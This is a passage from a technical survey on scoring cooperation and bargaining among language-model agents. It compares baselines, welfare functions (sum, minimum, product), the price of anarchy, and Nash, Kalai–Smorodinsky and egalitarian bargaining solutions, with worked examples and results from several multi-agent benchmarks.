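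The joint reward figures also look too good because they have no baseline. Two agents that ignored each other and took the shortest route whenever they could finish alone would score 1 on the independent boards, 0 on the mutually dependent ones and 0.5 on the asymmetric ones, which averages 0.50 over the whole test. The weakest model, Qwen-3-30B, scored 0.52, barely above this baseline. Rescaling the scores so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1 lowers the mean from 0.77 to 0.54.

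Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player, Red, may have failed to gain because models miss chances to profit from its position and settle for balanced deals. To profit, Red has to find a new route over blue squares and get Blue to cover more of it than Red gives back. In a second version of the game, where players swap chips on the spot, the researchers also counted trades that brought no benefit to a player that could finish alone. Both LLaMA models made far more of these trades than the other models did.

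Binding contracts produced only a few mutual gains on the asymmetric boards. Under one type of contract, the players agree in advance which squares each will pay for, and a program enforces the deal. The mean joint reward rose from 0.77 to 0.89. On asymmetric boards, Blue's average score rose by 68 per cent while Red's didn't change significantly, and both players beat their baselines on only 6 per cent of those boards. Under another type, the players agree to pay each other points for finishing. The mean joint reward barely changed, at 0.78, but both players beat their baselines on 10 per cent of the asymmetric boards.

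Mutual gains were more common in the version with immediate swaps, occurring on 20 per cent of asymmetric boards without a contract. Which model did better there depended on the measure. LLaMA Scout and Qwen-3-235B had nearly the same joint reward (0.86 and 0.84), but Scout achieved a mutual gain on 15 per cent of the asymmetric boards and Qwen-3-235B on 40 per cent.

A smaller experiment with mixed pairs shows that averaging scores before applying the test can mislead. On the mutually dependent boards, where both baselines are 0, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 60.9 points with a copy of itself. Paired with Qwen-3-30B, which moved first, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points and Qwen-3-30B averaged 51.5. Both averages are above zero, so both players appear to have gained. But finishing is worth at least 20 points, so GPT-4.1's average means that it reached the goal in at most three of the 20 games. Qwen-3-30B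 kept 6 of its 102 promises to pay for a move.

These results come from one small game and from models that newer ones have since overtaken, and most rest on a single run per board. The gap between joint reward and mutual gain doesn't depend on the models, though, because it follows from the scoring rules.

### Mutual defection as the baseline

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, measure payoffs against the equilibrium instead. Their benchmark uses four social dilemmas, each with a single equilibrium in which everyone defects:

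- The *prisoner's dilemma* works like the dilemma example, with smaller payoffs.
- In the *traveler's dilemma*, two sellers each name a price from \$2 to \$5. The cheaper one earns its price plus 2, and the dearer one earns that same low price minus 2.
- In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to entrust more money to another, whose business multiplies it by four. The second player decides whether to share the returns.
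- In the *public goods game*, three players choose whether to pay 1 unit each into a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally among all three.

Payoffs are scaled so that a player gets 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The next table shows the joint surplus, calculated as in the dilemma example, when one player in these games takes advantage of the rest.

| Game | All defect | All cooperate | One takes advantage | Joint surplus of that outcome | The others' position |
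|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 0.50 | Below baseline |
| Traveler's dilemma | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 6, 2 | 0.67 | At baseline |
| Trust game | 4, 4 | 10, 10 | 20, 0 | 1.00 | Below baseline |
| Public goods | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.67 | At baseline |

None of these outcomes is a mutual gain. In the trust game, the joint surplus is still at its full value when one player keeps all the returns, because the total is 20 whether or not the players share it. In the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, the outcome is even a Pareto improvement over mutual defection, since the others are exactly as well off as they would have been under it.

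Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in every possible combination and told each to maximise its own points. When the models played a game only once, with no way to reward or punish each other, the average rescaled payoff was 0.07. Defection was the most common choice of the five models from 2025 in every game, whether or not they reasoned step by step before answering. The sixth model, GPT-4o, released in 2024, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed in about a fifth of cases.

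The average is slightly positive, but the other models gained at GPT-4o's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 1, GPT-4o averaged 0.72 and the other five averaged between 1.06 and 1.28. Those five beat the baseline by defecting against GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. An individual score above zero is therefore not evidence of cooperation, even with a well-chosen baseline.

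Nor does a score near zero show that the models can't cooperate. In a single round, defection is what their instructions called for. To see what they would do when cooperation could pay, Tewolde and colleagues added four kinds of mechanism to the same games:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember recent rounds.
- **Reputation:** players meet new partners and see what those partners did before.
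- **Mediation:** players can hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

The average rose to 0.59 with repetition, 0.70 with mediation and 0.80 with contracts. Reputation helped least, with averages of 0.32 when players saw only their partner's own record and 0.23 when they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. In that simulation, the average rose to 0.99 with repetition and fell to 0.02 without any mechanism.

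All of these figures use mutual defection in the original game as their zero point. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each family of mechanisms can turn a mutual gain over an equilibrium into an equilibrium itself. For repetition and reputation, this requires that another round be likely enough. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the modified games have several equilibria and a baseline taken from them would have been ambiguous. Keeping the original baseline allows the mechanisms to be compared on a single scale.

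Even with contracts, some players can lose out when the average payoff is high. In the public goods game, the average payoff was 1.44, close to the 1.5 each player would get if everyone contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than it would have got if nobody had contributed. Claude's margin of error was large (0.62), so its shortfall may be due to chance, but even a real shortfall would not be visible in the group average.

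### The price of anarchy

Economists and computer scientists make a similar comparison to judge a game rather than an agent. The *price of anarchy* is the highest total payoff the players could reach, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the dilemma example, it is 6/2 = 3, so players who act in their own interest can lose two thirds of the available payoff. The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) explains that it measures the loss that would remain even if a benevolent coordinator could choose the equilibrium. The dilemma example has only one equilibrium, so both prices are 3. For the two countries, the price of anarchy is 8/4 = 2, but the price of stability is 1, because peace is an equilibrium and also gives the highest total payoff.

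The rescaled joint surplus measures how far a particular group of agents got from the equilibrium total towards the best total, while the price of anarchy measures how far apart those two totals are. An evaluator could use the price of anarchy to choose scenarios, since cooperative agents can add little to the total in a game where it is close to 1.

Researchers mostly use the price of anarchy to prove guarantees. In a first-price auction for a single item, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, every equilibrium achieves at least about 63.2 per cent of the best possible welfare. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) applies this result to markets of AI agents. It argues that a possible loss of 37 per cent could deter a platform from using these auctions, but that features of these markets often make the actual loss smaller.

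The price of anarchy changes when the same amount is added to every payoff. If every payoff in the dilemma example rises by 10, the players face the same choices, but the price falls from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.18. Shilov and colleagues describe the same effect in traffic. Adding a fixed stretch of road that every driver must use brings the price closer to 1, although nobody drives differently. Shilov and colleagues propose counting only what each player gains over a reference point. With the lowest payoff as the reference, the price in the dilemma example is 3 both before and after the increase.

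The equilibrium payoff can't be that reference, because the gain at equilibrium would then be zero and the ratio would be undefined. A baseline that works for scoring agents may therefore be unusable for measuring the game.

The standard definition of the price of anarchy also assumes that all players reach an equilibrium by pursuing their own interests, which language models don't always do. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) extends the measure to a model of opinion formation in which some players are language models, whose behaviour follows from their prompts and training. The price of anarchy then depends on the share of players that are language models, as well as on the rules of the game.

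## Social welfare functions as scores

The joint surplus and the price of anarchy both start from the players' total payoff, which is only one way to judge how well a group has done. A social welfare function is any rule that turns all players' payoffs into one number, and these rules differ in how far one player's gain can make up for another's loss.

### Sum, minimum and product

Evaluators mostly use three rules. In the formulas, uᵢ is player i's payoff and rᵢ is a reference level for that player, such as the disagreement point.

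- **Utilitarian welfare** is the sum of the payoffs, Σ uᵢ.
- **Egalitarian welfare** is the payoff of the worst-off player, min uᵢ. Some evaluators call it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by the position of its worst-off members.
- **Nash welfare** is the product of the players' gains above the reference level, Π (uᵢ − rᵢ).

The sum counts a unit of payoff the same whoever receives it. If a change lowers one player's payoff by 2 and raises another's by 3, welfare rises, even if the player who lost already had the least. The minimum counts only the worst-off player's payoff, so payoffs of 3 and 100 score no better than 3 and 3.

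The product of the players' gains is a compromise. It depends on percentage changes, so if one player's gain grows by half and the other's shrinks by a quarter, the product rises by an eighth. It is zero if any player gains nothing, however much the others gain. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement with the highest product.

The table applies the three rules to the dilemma example, with a reference level of 0 for the product.

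| Outcome | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (3, 3) | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| One defects (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation ranks first under every rule. Exploitation ranks last under the minimum and the product, but a close second under the sum, where it scores more than twice as much as mutual defection.

Over repeated rounds, the rules can also rank different outcomes first. If player 1 defects in every second round against a constant cooperator, the two players average 4 and 1.5. If they instead take turns exploiting each other, they average 2.5 each. The first pattern has the higher sum (5.5 against 5), but the second has the higher minimum (2.5 against 1.5) and a slightly higher product (6.25 against 6).

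Like the test for mutual gain, the minimum and the product depend on whether the evaluator averages before or after scoring. For the players who take turns, scoring each round and then averaging gives 0 for both measures, while averaging the payoffs first gives a minimum of 2.5 and a product of 6.25. The sum is 5 either way.

The product can also mislead when both players fall below the reference level, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. If the reference level is the payoff from random play, 2.25 each, mutual cooperation scores 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56, while mutual defection scores −1.25 × −1.25, or 1.56. The measure would therefore rank two players who both did worse than chance above two who cooperated throughout.

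One remedy is to set the reference level so low that nobody can fall below it. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of high-stakes test scenarios for language models, uses each player's lowest payoff in the game as the reference level. Another remedy is to give a score of zero to any outcome that leaves someone below the reference level.

In larger groups, the minimum and the product can be too strict. Suppose two of the five agents in Cleanup spend the whole run cleaning the river and never pick an apple, while the other three pick hundreds. The minimum and the product of payoffs, measured from a baseline of zero, are then both 0. They would also be 0 if nobody had cleaned and no apples had grown, so only the sum distinguishes the two cases.

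### Comparing one player's payoff with another's

A player's payoffs describe only that player's preferences, so doubling them all, or adding 10 to each, changes nobody's behaviour. They don't show whether a unit for player 1 is worth as much as a unit for player 2, but scoring an outcome by the sum or the minimum of the players' payoffs assumes that it is.

In the division example, which outcome scores highest depends on the welfare function. The sum is highest at (20, 0), because player 1 gets more out of each hour. The minimum is highest when payoffs are equal, at (6.67, 6.67), where player 2 gets two thirds of the hours to make up for her slower work.

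If we rescale player 2's payoffs by a factor of two, an hour yields one unit to either player. Every efficient split with u1 of at least 4 then has the same sum, 20, so the sum no longer favours either player. The equal split moves to ten hours each, which is (10, 5) in the old units.

The next table adds two more changes to player 2's numbers. It shows the best agreement under each rule, stated in the original units. The product rule multiplies the players' gains over the disagreement point.

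| Player 2's payoffs | Highest sum | Highest minimum | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (20, 0) | (6.67, 6.67) | (10, 5) |
| Doubled | Any efficient split with u1 of at least 4 | (10, 5) | (10, 5) |
| Tripled | (4, 8) | (12, 4) | (10, 5) |
| Raised by 10, with or without a lease | (20, 0) | (13.33, 3.33) | (10, 5) |

Tripling player 2's units moves the agreement with the largest sum from one end of the frontier to the other. Rescaling doesn't change which agreement has the largest product, because doubling her gains, for example, doubles every agreement's product. But the product at (10, 5) then rises from 50 to 100, so an evaluator still can't average raw products from different games.

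The economist John Harsanyi argued for summing payoffs in 1955. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, has consistent preferences over gambles, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. From these assumptions he proved that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual payoffs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and setting them requires comparing payoffs between people.

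Amartya Sen, another economist, later distinguished the comparisons that different rules require. The sum requires comparing gains, such as an extra unit for her and an extra unit for him, while the minimum requires comparing levels to know who is worse off. In the last row of the table, adding 10 to all of player 2's payoffs changes no gain, so the agreement with the highest sum stays the same, but it makes her look better off and moves the equal split in player 1's favour.

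A shared unit can settle the question for some purposes. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a benchmark in which language models negotiate as buyers and sellers over things like taxi rides and flats. It measures both sides' payoffs in money. The buyer's payoff is what the product is worth to the buyer, minus the price, plus the value of terms such as a quick delivery or a long lease. The seller's is the price minus the cost, plus the value of the same terms to the seller. Adding the two payoffs cancels out the price, so the sum is the value the contract creates, and the price only affects how the two sides split it.

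Because buyer and seller can pass money to each other, a contract with a higher sum of payoffs could always leave both better off, if the winner compensated the loser. That is a good reason to use the sum in a market, but it doesn't show that fifty dollars matters as much to a landlord as to a tenant who is short of rent.

Game points work in a similar way. An evaluator who cares only about apples can compare the agents in Cleanup by counting the apples each one collects. The comparison becomes doubtful when the points represent different people's interests or when a designer gives each player a separate scale.

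Cobben and colleagues accept that all three of their welfare measures require comparable payoffs, and offer symmetry as a justification. In a symmetric game, each player would face the other's payoffs if the two swapped places, which puts both on a common scale. In 85 per cent of their scenarios, the two players' payoffs are exact mirror images. But a language model, GPT-5.1, generated those payoffs to fit symmetric games, so the common scale comes from the design and isn't evidence about the people in the stories. The argument also wouldn't justify comparing the potters' payoffs, because their situations differ from the start.

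### Equality and sustainability in resource games

In Cleanup and similar games, researchers often report several measures side by side. Hughes and colleagues did so because they thought no single number could adequately track a group with mixed incentives. Besides the total return, they used three others:

- *Equality* shows how evenly the agents' returns are spread.
- *Sustainability* is the average time at which the agents collect their rewards.
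- *Contribution to the public good* is the number of squares of waste that all agents together remove from the river.

The formula for equality is one minus the Gini coefficient:

1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is agent i's return and N is the number of agents. The double sum adds up the differences in return between all pairs of agents. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 1/N when one agent earns everything.

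Hughes and colleagues measured sustainability in the game Harvest, where apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby and never return to a patch once agents have taken every apple. A run lasts 1,000 steps. Agents that clear the field in the first 100 steps score below 100, while agents that pick steadily throughout score about 500. A group that stood idle for 950 steps and collected apples only in the last 50 would score above 950, so a high score means little unless the total reward is also high.

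Equality has the same weakness, because a group can be equally poor. In the dilemma example, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both score 1, and exploitation scores 0.5. Five agents with one apple each also score 1. If four agents have 100 apples each and the fifth has 50, equality is only 0.91, although the fifth agent has fifty times as much as anyone in the one-apple group. When nobody picks any apples, the formula divides by zero.

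Negative returns are a worse problem because they can push equality outside its intended range of 0 to 1. In both games, agents can fine each other, which lowers the return of the agent imposing the fine by 1 and that of its target by 50. If two agents finish with returns of 10 and −9, equality is −8.5.

Fines also distort the total return. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues trained agents to dislike earning less than others, and these agents kept the apples growing by fining those that picked too many. The group ate more apples but lost a great deal to the fines, so Hughes and colleagues reported the number of apples eaten separately from the total return.

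None of these measures shows who did the work. In Cleanup, groups of agents trained to dislike earning *more* than others earned a large total, and two of the five agents did a large and steady share of the cleaning. The contribution measure would be 200 squares whether two agents cleaned 100 each or all five cleaned 40 each.

An evaluator can measure this labour disparity by applying the Gini formula to the number of squares each agent cleaned instead of to the agents' returns. The coefficient is 0.6 in the first case and 0 in the second. A high value isn't necessarily a fault, since a group may save time by letting two members specialise in cleaning, but it suggests unfairness if those two also collect the fewest apples.

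Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, kept the combination of a total and an equality measure. They trained agents to care about both the size and the evenness of everyone's returns in Cleanup and Harvest. These agents earned more in total, and shared it more equally, than standard learning agents and agents like those of Hughes and colleagues. The training objective builds on a formula that economists use, and it connects the three welfare functions:

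(Σ wᵢ · uᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights wᵢ set how much each player counts, and ρ, which can't exceed 1, sets the concern for equality. With equal weights that add up to 1, the formula gives the average payoff at ρ = 1, so it ranks outcomes exactly as the sum does. As ρ approaches 0, it ranks them as the product of payoffs measured from zero does, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum payoff. In this formula, an agent is unconcerned about inequity only at ρ = 1, although Wei and colleagues describe an agent with ρ = 0 that way. An evaluator who doesn't want to commit to one rule could compute scores for several values of ρ and check whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

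### Where the three rules agree

Cobben and colleagues checked how often the choice of rule affects which outcome counts as best. Their benchmark has 1,535 short stories about risks from AI, each structured as one of six two-player, two-choice games. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. A language model reads each side's version of the story and recommends an action. Its score is the share of stories in which the two recommendations produce the highest welfare. In the main results, the same model advises both sides.

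The sum, the minimum and the product agreed on the best outcome in 90 per cent of the stories. All the exceptions were versions of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The sum is 6 whether one or both swerve, but the minimum is higher when both do (3 rather than 1), and so is the product (9 rather than 5).

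Ties like this are common in the benchmark. Mutual restraint has the highest sum outright in 61 per cent of its 379 Chicken stories and ties with a one-sided concession in 33 per cent. The one-sided concession has the highest sum in the remaining 6 per cent.

The measures agree elsewhere largely because of which games Cobben and colleagues chose. Four of the six are coordination games or close to it, in which some matching pair of choices gives both players more than any mismatch, so any sensible rule will favour a match. The prisoner's dilemma leaves more room for disagreement, but in all 490 stories of that type, mutual cooperation has a higher total payoff than exploitation. The difference averages 56 per cent of the range between the highest and lowest payoffs in the story, though it is only 20 per cent in the dilemma example.

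Cobben and colleagues also tested how far the results depend on the exact payoffs. They redrew them 1,000 times in each story, keeping the players' order of preference and, in the prisoner's dilemma, the higher total for mutual cooperation. The outcome with the highest total changed in 67 per cent of the draws for Chicken but never in the other five games. The fifteen models' scores fell by 8 points on average, yet no model moved more than two places in the ranking. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the main finding that models reach the best outcome 61 per cent of the time.

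The 90 per cent figure applies only to scores that reward the best outcome and nothing else. In the dilemma example, such a score is 0 for both exploitation and mutual defection, which hides the fact that the sum and the minimum rank them in opposite orders. An evaluator who averages welfare over all outcomes should expect the rules to diverge more often.

### Close rankings in a simulated market

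AgenticPay is a benchmark of 160 negotiation tasks, from one buyer and one seller to markets with several of each. Its scores are graded, and Liu and colleagues reported all three welfare functions alongside their own measure. They divide each side's payoff by the largest joint surplus any contract could create, so the two results, r_b for the buyer and r_s for the seller, add up to at most 1. A negotiation that fails or leaves one side with a loss gets a welfare of zero.

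Their main measure, GlobalScore, consists mostly of the product 4 · r_b · r_s. The product equals 1 if the two sides create the whole surplus and share it equally. It falls to 0.64 if they create the whole surplus but split it 80 to 20, or if they split it evenly but create only 80 per cent of it. A valid deal earns 20 points out of 100 even if one side gains nothing, and the product adds up to 80 more. Each extra round of talks reduces the whole score by 1 per cent.

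| Model | GlobalScore | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 0.54 | 0.148 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 0.41 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1 | 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 0.29 | 0.085 | 0.044 |

Gemini leads in every column, and the two smaller open models are always at the bottom. Only models ranked close together change places. GPT-5.4 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GlobalScore but behind it on all three welfare functions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.4 closing deals more reliably, as it ran out of time in 3.1 per cent of tasks, against 7.5 per cent for Claude. The 0.8-point difference between the two models is in any case smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs, which was about 1 point for each model.

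Qwen has a clearly higher sum than InternVL. Its minimum and product are very slightly lower, but Liu and colleagues treat the two models as tied on both. Qwen's deals created more value but shared it less evenly. The worse-off side got 24 per cent of the total surplus in Qwen's deals and 29 per cent in InternVL's.

Averaging the results for buyers and sellers separately would have hidden how uneven the deals were. GPT-5.4 scored 34.9 as a buyer and 32.8 as a seller, but the worse-off side in its deals got only 29 per cent of the surplus. The two averages were close because the buyer did badly in some deals and the seller did badly in others.

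Changing an assumption about payoffs altered the ranking more than changing the rule did. Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts as if better terms brought diminishing returns, so that cutting a fourth day from the delivery time was worth less than cutting the first. Under the product rule, Claude then moved ahead of Gemini, 0.071 to 0.068. The models had negotiated under the original payoffs and might have made other deals under the new ones. Even so, an evaluator who uses a common currency and a single welfare function can get a different winner by valuing the contract terms differently.

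### When one party loses out

The case for reporting the lowest party's score is clearest in negotiations with many parties, where a majority can reach a deal at one party's expense. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends an earlier test of this kind. Six parties, all played by the same language model, negotiate over five issues in a construction project, such as how tall to build a tower. Each party has a private score sheet, with a maximum of 100, and a minimum score it should accept. A deal succeeds if at least five of the six parties reach their minimum, including the two that hold a veto.

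Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added the three welfare functions to check whether the parties were ganging up on one of them. They report that the minimum and the product mostly followed the same pattern as the sum over the rounds, and conclude that no single party was dominating. They illustrate this with charts for one weak and one strong model. The similar patterns are weak evidence for that conclusion, because two measures can rise and fall together while one party stays far behind the rest.

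Their own success rates are evidence against this. In the basic version of the game, Qwen2.5-72B reached a successful deal in 17 of 20 runs (85 per cent), but none of those deals satisfied all six parties, so each left exactly one party below its minimum. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80 per cent of runs, also without a unanimous deal. The two strongest models, both versions of DeepSeek-R1, satisfied all six parties in 55 and 65 per cent of runs.

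The welfare functions could fail to reflect this because Carrasco Pollo and colleagues applied them to raw scores. A party that needed 60 points and got 50 still adds 50 to the sum and multiplies the product by 50. If another party needed only 30 and got 40, the first party doesn't even have the lowest score. Subtracting each party's minimum before applying the functions would give the first party −10 and the second +10, and the lowest gain would be negative in all 17 of those deals.

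The comparison between models also depended heavily on the choice of game. Qwen2.5-72B did best of three models in the basic game (85 per cent, against 80 for Mistral-Small and 55 for GPT-4o mini). Mistral-Small came first in another game, with 40 per cent against Qwen's 30, but failed every time in a third, where Qwen succeeded in 80 per cent of runs. Success rates also varied with the reasoning steps the prompt asked for, from 5 to 65 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 80 to 95 per cent for Qwen. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues concluded that the benchmark doesn't support an objective comparison of models, and a better welfare function alone would not change that.

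## Bargaining solutions as benchmarks

A welfare function ranks whole outcomes, so it can't show whether one player took too much. Suppose player 1 in the division example is the focal agent and signs a lease that pays him 12 and player 2 4. To judge whether 12 is too much, an evaluator needs a target payoff for each player. Equality doesn't give a single target, because splitting the hours equally pays 10 and 5, while splitting the payoffs equally gives each player 6.67. A bargaining solution sets the target by a fixed rule that uses only the feasible agreements and the disagreement point.

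In the dilemma example, if the players bargain over long-run averages with mutual defection as the disagreement point, all the solutions below give them 3 each. The solutions differ in games where the players start from unequal positions.

### Nash's solution

Nash's 1950 paper doesn't model offers and counter-offers. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable rule should meet, now called axioms, and proved that only one rule meets them all:

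- **Efficiency:** the selected agreement lies on the Pareto frontier.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping the two players leaves the problem unchanged, they receive equal payoffs.
- **Independence of units:** multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which agreement the rule selects.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if some agreements become impossible but the selected one is still available, the rule still selects it.

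The rule is to choose the agreement with the highest product of gains,

(u1 − d1) · (u2 − d2)

where d1 and d2 are the disagreement payoffs and neither player may end up below them. In the division example, u1 equals 20 − 2·u2 along the sloping frontier, so the product is (20 − 2·u2) · u2. It peaks at u2 = 5, which gives the agreement (10, 5) and a product of 50. At that point, one more hour for player 2 would raise her payoff by 10 per cent and lower player 1's by 10 per cent. At (12, 4), the same hour would raise hers by 12.5 per cent and cost him only 8.3 per cent, so the product would still grow.

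The example also shows how the axioms lead to this answer. If player 2 had enough clay for all 20 hours, and we measured player 1's payoff in units of 10 and player 2's in units of 5, the two payoffs would add up to 2 everywhere on the frontier. The problem would then be the same for both players, so efficiency and symmetry would require a payoff of 1 each, which is (10, 5) in the original units. The actual limit of 16 hours of clay rules out only agreements that give player 2 more than 8, so (10, 5) is still available and remains the solution.

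Roth showed in 1977 that the efficiency axiom can be replaced with a requirement that both players gain something over disagreement. Combined with the other three axioms, this requirement still leads to Nash's solution, so an evaluator can start from mutual gain without assuming efficiency.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, and Kalai's

The last axiom is the most disputed. It makes player 2's supply of clay irrelevant as long as she has enough for ten hours, even if ten hours is the most she could use and player 1 could use twenty. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced this axiom with individual monotonicity, which applies when a player's opportunities improve. If player 1's best possible payoff stays the same, and the most player 2 could get alongside each of player 1's possible payoffs rises or stays the same, then player 2's assigned payoff must not fall.

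Nash's solution violates it. Suppose a small second bench lets player 2 do some of her work while player 1 has the studio, so that agreements are feasible if u1 + 4·u2 is at most 36, with u1 still at most 20 and u2 at most 8. For any payoff to player 1, player 2 can now get at least as much as before. Yet Nash's solution moves from (10, 5) to (18, 4.5), so player 2 loses half a unit when the bench is added.

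The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of their best possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. The best payoffs in the division example are 20 and 8, so player 1 must get 2.5 times as much as player 2. The point on the frontier with this ratio is (11.1, 4.4), where each player gets 56 per cent of their best payoff. With the second bench, the solution moves to (13.8, 5.5), and both players gain.

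Like Nash's solution, it doesn't depend on the units of each player's payoffs. If we double player 2's payoffs, the best payoffs become 20 and 16, and the solution becomes (11.1, 8.9), which describes the same lease.

Kalai proposed another solution in 1977, in which the players' gains keep a fixed proportion. The most common version, which economists call the egalitarian solution, makes the gains equal. It gives (6.67, 6.67) in the division example. Unlike the other two solutions, it depends on comparing one player's units with the other's. The table shows how the three solutions change with the amount of clay.

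| Player 2's clay | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Kalai (equal gains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | (10, 5) | (10, 5) | (6.7, 6.7) |
| 16 hours | (10, 5) | (11.1, 4.4) | (6.7, 6.7) |
| 10 hours | (10, 5) | (13.3, 3.3) | (5, 5) |

When player 2 has enough clay for ten hours, requiring equal gains leaves five studio hours empty, because she can't use them and player 1 may not gain more than she does. An evaluator can let player 1 use those hours, for payoffs of 10 and 5, but then his payoff would fall to 6.7 if player 2 bought more clay and had enough for 16 hours.

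This conflict casts doubt on a claim in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) write there that both the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and an efficient version of the egalitarian solution satisfy a stronger form of monotonicity, under which nobody loses when any payoff rises. The table contradicts this for Kalai–Smorodinsky too. Extending the clay from 16 to 20 hours removes no possible agreement, but player 1's payoff falls from 11.1 to 10. An evaluator who wants agents never to lose by creating new opportunities for their partners should use Kalai's original rule and accept some waste.

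### Fallbacks and threats

All three solutions depend on the disagreement point. Suppose player 2 finds a friend's kitchen where she could earn 4 on her own. The disagreement point becomes (0, 4), and Nash's solution maximises u1 · (u2 − 4) instead of u1 · u2. This gives (6, 7), so player 2 gets two units more than before, although the studio and the potters' skills are the same. Each unit she adds to her fallback raises her payoff in Nash's solution by half a unit.

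The next table adds a case in which both potters could work elsewhere. Player 1 could earn 8 in his shed, and player 2 could earn 1 at her kitchen table.

| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Kalai (equal gains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (10, 5) | (11.1, 4.4) | (6.7, 6.7) |
| (0, 4) | (6, 7) | (7.2, 6.4) | (4, 8) |
| (8, 1) | (13, 3.5) | (13, 3.5) | (11.3, 4.3) |

In the last case, player 2 might threaten to report both home workshops to the council if player 1 refuses her terms. Carrying out the threat would lower her payoff by 1 and his by 8. If he believes her, the disagreement point drops to (0, 0) and her Nash target rises from 3.5 to 5. The two then sign a lease, so she never has to carry out the threat. Nash extended his theory in 1953 to players who choose their threats before they bargain.

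This is a problem for a benchmark because an agent can move the target it is scored against. If the evaluator takes the disagreement point from the run itself, after the threat, the lease at (10, 5) looks perfectly fair. Measured from the original disagreement point of (8, 1), player 2 got 1.5 more than her target and player 1 got 3 less. The final payoffs don't show whether an agent improved its own alternatives by honest effort or damaged its partner's.

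An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the disagreement point from the rules of the game before the run begins. Wyse and colleagues' solo baseline works this way, since it depends on the board, not on what the players do. But the agent then gets no credit for a real alternative it finds during the run.

The negotiation benchmark AgenticPay has this limitation in its markets with several sellers. Liu and colleagues count both sides' gains from zero, even when a buyer has another offer to turn to. If a rival seller's offer is worth 30 per cent of the largest possible surplus to the buyer, Nash's solution with that offer as the fallback would divide the surplus 65 to 35 in the buyer's favour. The product term in AgenticPay's GlobalScore would give this deal 0.91 and an equal split the maximum of 1. The penalty is small here, but it grows as the rival offer improves.

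### Turning a solution into a score

A bargaining solution is a pair of payoffs, and an evaluator has to decide how to score agreements that miss it. The table compares three common methods for the division example, with Nash's (10, 5) as the target. The distance column gives the straight-line distance from the target, so lower is better. The product ratio divides the agreement's product of gains by the highest possible product, 50. The last column gives player 1's share of the total payoff, which is 0.67 at the target.

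| Agreement | Empty hours | Distance | Product ratio | Player 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| (12, 4) | 0 | 2.24 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| (8, 6) | 0 | 2.24 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| (10, 4) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| (8, 4) | 4 | 2.24 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| (16, 2) | 0 | 6.71 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| (4, 8) | 0 | 6.71 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| (2, 1) | 16 | 8.94 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

Distance penalises a miss in any direction. If player 1 is the focal agent, he gets the same score whether he takes two hours too many, gives two hours away, or agrees to a lease that leaves four hours empty. Distance can even penalise an improvement. Suppose the potters have agreed on (10, 4), with two hours empty, and player 1 then takes those hours. He gains 2 and player 2 loses nothing, but the distance from the target more than doubles. Distance also depends on units. Dividing each player's payoffs by that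 player's best payoff removes the dependence on units but doesn't solve the other problems.

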